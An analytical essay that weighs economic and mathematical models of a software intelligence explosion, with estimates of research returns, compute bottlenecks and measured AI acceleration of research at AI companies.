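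Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. The efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Comparing this with growth in the number of researchers gives an estimate for r of 0.8 to 2.4. At the low end, progress slows down, while at the high end each doubling takes a third less time than the last. They add that an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI found r to be at least as high for language models, and they conclude that r is probably above one.

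I would not put much weight on that "probably".

 

OpenAI measured training efficiency in the same field from 2012 to 2019 and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine. With the same growth in researchers, that alone would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8. Counting researchers is also crude, since the average newcomer to a booming field may be less productive than the pioneers. The count also leaves out the researchers' computing power, which grew enormously over the decade, so some of the progress attributed to people came from hardware. Efficiency measures bias the estimate in the other direction because they miss new abilities, such as following instructions. Eth and Davidson think these have mattered more than doing old tasks more efficiently.

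Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. More duplication means a lower λ, and p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last when λ is 1, but only 9% less when λ is 0.5. A million copies of one model could easily duplicate each other's work more than a million different people would.

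Davidson and Tom Houlden built these uncertainties into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assumed that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

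The initial speed-up accounts for much of this. At eight times the usual pace, three years' worth of progress takes four and a half months, even if the pace never increases further. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figures for how far software could improve come largely from researchers' guesses. Their result is best read as conditional on those guesses being about right.

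### Growth without an asymptote

All of these models raise A to a power, and this choice has a large effect on the results. With a power above one, every accelerating path ends in a vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that with other formulas, growth can accelerate without reaching an asymptote.

Suppose A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number. The nth doubling then takes time roughly proportional to 1/n. Because the doublings keep getting shorter, A eventually outgrows every exponential. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. If A instead grows at a rate proportional to A², the doubling times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which add up to only 2.

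The paper acknowledges that few formulas fall in this gap between exponential growth and an asymptote. Allowing for delays makes the gap much wider. The growth equation assumes that every improvement helps with research at once, but a new model can't help until someone has built it. The paper calls the time for one turn of the loop the *generation time*.

Suppose a system starts at level 2 and gains the square of its current level per unit of time. If it improves continuously, the equation reaches infinity after half a unit. If it improves in steps of one unit, it goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but the level is finite after every step because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum.

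An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic complexity theory, described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them take over the research. After the first two-year doubling, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Even a small gain on each turn would then produce an asymptote, as long as the gains add up without limit. If the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum is infinite, and no gain per turn is large enough to produce an asymptote.

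This also makes an explosion hard to recognise in advance. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach an asymptote. Someone applying the standard equation to those three months might still conclude that it was heading for one. The paper argues that, without strong assumptions about the formula, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Without such assumptions, the estimates of r can't do so either.

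### How long does one turn take?

A hard takeoff doesn't need an asymptote. The system went from 2 to over three million in four generations, which could take four weeks or four years depending on how long each generation lasts.

The main training run for a leading language model takes weeks or months. Suppose one cycle of self-improvement, including research and testing, takes three months. Two cycles then fit in six months, and each would have to raise efficiency about 32-fold to produce a thousandfold gain. If a cycle took two weeks, 13 would fit, and a 1.7-fold gain from each would be enough. For comparison, central estimates of recent software progress are about 3-fold to 6-fold per year.

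Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training runs. If efficiency doubled each time and developers used all of the gain to save time, a three-month run would shrink to six weeks, then to three weeks, and even an infinite series of runs would take only six months in total. But this only produces an equally good model sooner, and a developer who wants a better one has to give up some of the saved time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is also very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

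Some self-improvement loops are already much faster than training. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The paper predicts that the fast loops will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are consistent with this, since it still failed half of its test problems after 80 rounds of such edits.

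Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how a small delayed part of a process can set its pace. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research could work similarly, with gains from quick edits fading out on their own and slow training runs keeping progress going. Yudkowsky offers the reactor only as an illustration, and it doesn't show that gains from quick edits must fade.

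*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that progress could plausibly begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. The speed of the faster exponential depends on the minimum generation time. If each generation doubles efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes ten months with one-month generations and ten days with one-day generations. The paper doesn't estimate the minimum, but it suggests requiring leading companies to report their current generation times. It also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

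### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence but argues that no one has given good reason to expect explosive growth afterwards. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the record of research is evidence against it. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process of self-improvement, and that physical limits will eventually slow it.

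The growth equation partly answers this objection, since it already assumes that ideas get harder to find. Whether growth accelerates depends on how much harder they get, and Thorstad's own example of Moore's law is surprisingly favourable to acceleration. Over 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. This gives an r of about 5. If chips had supplied all the research labour, and twice the transistors had meant twice the labour, each doubling would have taken about 43% less time than the one before. Real chips also need factories, so the process could not have been this simple, and the returns to chip research are weak evidence about software. But the example does show that growth can be self-accelerating even when research productivity falls steeply.

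Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction. For the games, this partly reflects the choice of measure, since steady gains in rating mean exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. The growth equation also doesn't require smarter AIs, only more of them for the same compute. But if the AIs become more numerous without becoming smarter, the model supports an explosion in research labour, and someone still has to show that this labour would produce a vastly superhuman AI.

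Thorstad's best point is that one moment early in the history of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a more intelligent designer produces proportionately more intelligent machines and offered the difference between Alan Turing and an average person as evidence. The later estimates of r are better evidence than Chalmers's example. The estimate for image recognition covers ten years and about 13 doublings, more than the ten needed for a thousandfold gain. But those were the first 13 doublings of a young field, and a takeoff would start after human researchers had already taken the easier steps.

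Thorstad illustrates how such a projection can fail with a 1960 model of world population. Population had been growing faster than exponentially, and the model's curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

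## Does a fixed supply of research compute stop the process?

The growth equation treats AI research as pure labour, but much of the work is trial and error. Nobody can calculate in advance whether a new mix of training data will improve a model, so researchers train one model with it and one without it, and compare the two. These comparisons use research compute, the computing power for testing new methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

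If a million AIs joined the research staff and the company bought no more chips, the AIs would have to share the existing chips to run experiments. How much faster research would go depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number saying how easily one input replaces another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. The standard formula for research effort F, given research compute K and labour L, is

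F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If the weights are equal and research compute stays at 1, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1 + 1/L) at σ = 0.5. A hundredfold rise in labour then raises research effort from 1 to about 1.98, and effort stays below 2 however much labour grows. At σ = 2 the formula becomes F = ((1 + √L)/2)², and the same rise in labour raises research effort to about 30.

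| Labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Upper limit | 2 | none | none |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one eventually caps output, whereas above one they are substitutes. The cap also depends on the inputs' weights. At σ = 0.5 it is 1/γ, where γ is the weight on compute, so raising that weight from one half to two thirds lowers the cap from 2 to 1.5.

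Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation. They assume an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, so the supply of labour rises with the efficiency of the software, while the number of chips stays the same. In terms of r, the returns to research, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

- If σ is above one, r must be above one, just as it must when research needs only labour.
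- If σ is exactly one, r must be above 1/(1−γ).
- If σ is below one, ideas must get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

Even the middle condition is hard to meet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. For a company that minimises its costs, γ equals that share, so r would have to be above 3 to meet the condition. Ho and Whitfill estimate r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

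### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. σ is 2 if companies use four times as much compute per employee when its relative price halves, and 0.5 if they use 1.4 times as much.

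Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But this estimate treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models being built. Testing an idea for a giant model may require a fairly large test model, so they also measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They divided research compute by the compute used to train frontier models, then multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its frontier models also take ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before.

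With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly that they outweighed the fall in the price of each operation. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

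#### The missing data on research compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, their two estimates would not be affected, but both could be wrong if it changed over time.

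The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it means that every company in the data could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The data therefore contain no evidence of what companies do when that number changes. Once the calculation allows for training compute, only headcount is left to explain, and the −0.10 mostly reflects how little headcount varied with the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

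Epoch AI's figures for the same year imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. The two sources probably define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite ratios similar to Epoch AI's for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

Whitfill and Wu defend the second estimate by arguing that allowing for training compute should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right measure. This argument is weak because they calculated research compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides of their equation. Such an error could change the result even if raw compute were the right measure.

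The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the condition for an explosion is far stricter below one. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower estimate is also consistent with an elasticity of exactly one. Even an elasticity of 0.89 would leave a lot of room for acceleration, since with equal weights research effort could rise more than 300-fold before reaching its limit.

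Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and both Whitfill and Wu are among those colleagues.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that research needs experiments, but that their number can rise even when the number of chips does not. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A company can also run twice as many AI researchers.

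If this is right, the elasticity no longer decides whether there is an explosion. Let A again stand for the efficiency of the software. Experiments now rise in proportion to A × K and labour in proportion to A × L. The formula has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

Research effort rises in proportion to A at any value of σ, even if the inputs are perfect complements, because they grow together. The condition for an explosion is again that r is above one.

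An AI company usually uses a better algorithm to train a better model with all the chips it has. Suppose it finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient. An experiment on a model as good as last year's now takes half as much compute. But the new frontier model uses as many operations as the old one did, so an experiment at, say, 1% of its size takes as much compute as before. The company therefore can't run any more near-frontier experiments than it could last year, which is why Whitfill and Wu leave algorithmic progress out of their count.

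The company could avoid this by keeping its frontier model at the same level for a while, using every gain to run more experiments and more AI researchers, and training a much better model at the end. This would work only if the lessons from the smaller experiments held for the larger model. There is a real risk that they would not, since the transformer and some other major discoveries became more valuable with scale. The gains would also have to help experiments about as much as they help the AI researchers. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers only need to run a model that already exists. If the compute needed for training fell more slowly than the compute needed to run a model, experiments would still become the scarce input.

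Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential. The world has been able to run fewer of them every year over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer experiments would have meant less progress regardless of the number of researchers. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers rose sharply over the same period. Larger models also made earlier discoveries more valuable, which could have hidden a slowdown in new ones.

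### Getting more out of each experiment

Another way around the limit is to run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier model's size is reliable, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand tests. If AIs learned to draw the same conclusions from tests at a ten-thousandth of the size, it would be enough for ten thousand. This gain would remain as frontier models grew, because it comes from shrinking the test relative to the frontier model.

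However, the gain happens only once unless the fraction keeps shrinking. At σ = 0.5, ten times as many experiments would raise the limit on research effort from 2 to 20, where effort would stop growing again. Eventually the test models would also become too small to be informative. If a model is too small to solve any problem in a maths test, its score can't show which of two ways of teaching it maths is better.

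AIs could also stop bad experiments early. Suppose nine out of ten ideas fail, and a skilled researcher can recognise a failure after a tenth of the planned run. Ten experiments then use the compute of 1.9 full runs, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas. An AI that could tell in advance which idea would work would run only that one, using a tenth of the compute needed for ten full runs. Extra skill could not save more compute than that unless the AI also came up with better ideas or learned more from each run. Today's frontier models were too optimistic when researchers tested them on judging research proposals, so they are still some way from saving even this much.

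Both kinds of saving speed up research on a fixed number of chips, and together they could speed it up a lot. But unless the savings keep growing, they raise the limit without removing it. Davidson accepts that AIs will eventually optimise their experiments as far as possible, but he expects this to happen late in the process.

He also points out that not every improvement requires experiments that use a lot of compute. AIs could write better software around an existing model, or use a model's output to produce better training data. A bottleneck would have to block all such routes to stop progress. This is a fair point, but the routes that use the least compute, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits to its own tools, have produced only limited gains on their own.

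Davidson mentions that an unlimited number of AIs could replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he doesn't suggest this is practical. The AIs would also run on chips, and running the experiment would take far less computing.

### How low is the limit?

Some sceptics take their elasticity from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI post that uses an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The post says that at this value a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold limit, but the growth equation gives a similar one under plausible assumptions.

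With equal weights on compute and labour, an elasticity of 0.7 limits research effort to about five times its present level. Suppose AI labour is abundant enough to reach this limit on the first day, software efficiency was previously growing 3-fold a year, r is 1.4, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Progress then starts at five times its previous pace but slows as ideas get harder to find. After about a year, efficiency has risen nearly tenfold and is again growing at a rate of 3-fold a year.

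A slightly higher elasticity changes the result a great deal. At 0.83, the limit on research effort is 32 times the present level. Under the same assumptions, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes two months, and progress stays above its starting pace for 15 months, by which time efficiency has risen about 130-fold. So a firm limit on research effort can still allow a few months of very rapid progress.

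Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives limits from about 2 to 100. He thinks the true value for AI research is higher than most of these, probably between 0.83 and 1, for several reasons:

- The estimates describe what happens when a business gets more workers of the same kind. They don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times.
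- Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks.
- Most of the estimates imply limits that he finds too low to believe. He considers a limit below 10 implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

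The last reason depends on people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and on the weights, which Davidson sets equal. If compute's weight is two thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a limit of about 8 instead of 32. Someone confident that the limit is above 10 should then infer an elasticity above 0.83, while someone who trusts the economists' estimates should expect a much earlier slowdown.

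Davidson says the exact elasticity makes little difference within his preferred range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because under the formula a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 32 if the elasticity is one, but by only about 10 if it is 0.83.

Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He and Houlden also kept hardware fixed in their simulations for Forethought, and concluded that AI progress, averaged over a year, would not become 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift.

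#### What would settle it

Davidson's strongest objection to using elasticities borrowed from economics is that economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital has varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. With equal weights in the formula, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Noisy data could easily fail to distinguish these results, but a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 1.98 in the first case and by 30 in the second. The limited range of the data also makes it hard to be confident that the elasticity is high.

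Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run internal experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. They also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people, and a still cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The formula implies that managers' answers about doubling would provide very little information about σ. The version with AI labour looks much more promising, because a company can give one team a hundred times as many AI workers as another without hiring anyone.

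### What if people are the scarce input?

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, studies a different bottleneck, a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can replace human researchers completely, but in Tadepalli's model AI can do a growing share of research tasks and never all of them. The tasks are complements, so progress on the easy ones can't fully make up for a lack of progress on the others.

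This model separates two ways for AI to improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but the share of research tasks it can do stays fixed, people become the bottleneck. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, research effort is at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could produce alone. At σ = 0.5, an AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise effort at most 100-fold, however efficient it becomes. At 99%, the limit is 10,000-fold. For research effort to keep growing past these limits, the share of tasks left to people has to keep shrinking.

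If only capability improves, AI labour becomes the bottleneck. AI can do more kinds of work, but the total supply of labour doesn't grow. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Tadepalli calculates the returns to research for each. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, so each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that an acceleration needs. The estimate comes from comparing efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year.

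The estimate for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli also uses METR's test tasks to estimate how many hours of research go into tasks of each length, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The 60% figure is shaky because only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and they were automatically scored tests rather than real research.

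Both estimates are above one, but the uncertainty is large. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. In another 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

The range for efficiency gains is wide because the sources disagree. One source, based on the falling price of running open models, gives about 3.2-fold a year. Another counts only improvements that help equally at every scale and gives about 9% a year. At 9%, the returns for efficiency would be about 0.1 and progress would not accelerate. Tadepalli gives the 9% estimate a weight of one sixth, partly because it concerns training, while the model is about the cost of running AIs. But it is the only one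 of the four estimates that excludes gains that depended on larger computers, so it deserves some attention in a debate about fixed hardware.

The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This compute may still have affected the estimates, because companies used far more of it every year while making the gains that Tadepalli measures. Ho and Whitfill's method counts it as a research input alongside staff. With compute included, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the estimated returns for efficiency fall from 1.07 to 0.8. On that estimate, software progress would slow even if research compute kept pace with AI labour.

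## Is AI's help with AI research already strong enough to sustain itself?

Most estimates of the returns to research describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the work, whereas today it does only some. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this partial help already produces a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They tentatively conclude that it does not, although they think the feedback is getting stronger.

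### Adding up the feedback loops

Their test uses elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another in percentage terms. Better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement in two ways. They directly change how hard the next improvement is to find. They also make the model more capable, and a more capable model helps researchers find improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the second route the core feedback loop. They multiply the elasticities along each route and then add the routes together. Acceleration sustains itself if

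direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → speed of improvement) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the speed of improvement by 0.4%. Suppose it also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the speed by another 0.2%. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so progress fades unless someone adds people or chips. If a more capable model were twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, and progress would accelerate. This total plays the same role as the growth exponent p in the Jones equation.

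The elasticities can change, so passing the test today doesn't guarantee passing it next year. The calculation also leaves out feedback loops that run through the economy, partly because they are slower. In these loops, revenue from better models buys chips and data.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in the test with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates this single score from many benchmarks, more than 40 according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 458* (2026). The index builds on the capability score in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper but uses a different scale. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to roughly double the length of the tasks a model can complete in METR's tests. A one-point gain is small, like the improvement from Claude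 Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

The test then comes down to three numbers, which must multiply to more than one:

1. The return to research, which is r from the growth models. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The gain in capability from better algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, and the calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.
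3. The gain in research effort from each extra point. There is almost no direct evidence for this number.

The first two numbers determine how large the third has to be. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the next model gains 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort also has to double to keep the growth rate from falling. A 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point (the exact threshold is 1/6.5, or 0.154, in natural logarithms). Anthropic would pass the test if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

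Cunningham and colleagues' baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic employees surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

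Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the employees very likely overestimated their gains, and the survey was about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The survey also measured only people's work, but research needs compute too. If compute accounts for two thirds of research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one, a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, about a fifth of what the test requires. Naam likewise estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

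### Which assumptions matter most?

The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates of that rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues vary widely. The table shows the threshold for different estimates, assuming research inputs still triple each year and nothing else changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
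|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The first two rows use Gundlach and colleagues' figures for small models and frontier models. The last row uses a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all stages of development, including those after pre-training. With Ho's estimate, 9% per point would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's earlier figure of 1.89 for the return to research would lower the threshold to 8%, which 9% also exceeds. So the conclusion that AI's help is too weak depends on choosing the 3-fold estimate over other published estimates.

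The assumption that better algorithms are as good as more chips biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If the best algorithms help mainly on larger computers, a system with fixed hardware gains fewer than 4.5 points from each doubling of efficiency, so each point has to contribute more for progress to sustain itself.

Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9%, but the last six points would have contributed about 18% each, enough to pass. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's contribution to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

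They also suggest estimating the third number from spending. Older data imply that making an AI researcher one point better is as useful as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AIs gives the gain in research effort. At 30%, the loop would pass the test if that share were just over half, but at 15% it would fall slightly short even if the share were the entire budget. The 15% to 30% range is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and models. No company has published the spending share, which may be changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

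### How much of the work does AI do?

Companies publish more about how much work AI does than about how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising this work only at a high level, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none entirely on its own. These are Anthropic's own figures, and its own models made the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

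OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

AI can write a large share of a project's code without speeding up research much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 writing code, 30 reviewing and correcting it, and 50 choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 80 days, so research becomes only 1.25 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if there is more code to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review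 became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but some of those lines may be code that nobody would previously have bothered to write.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The newest evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October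 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this estimate as very uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, which would mean AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

This seriously weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. That was easier to defend when only released models could be compared. METR's figures include several that Anthropic had not released, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is much harder to dispute with them included. Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, at least 1.5-fold in the Opus 5.5 system card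 and about 1.7-fold in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

But a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. Training compute did not grow faster than before, but it may well have kept growing, and the test is what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing. A single large improvement in AI assistance could double the speed of research for a while before harder ideas slowed it down again.

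In staff surveys, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Both could be true, because under the same assumptions about compute as before, a 12-fold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.3-fold.

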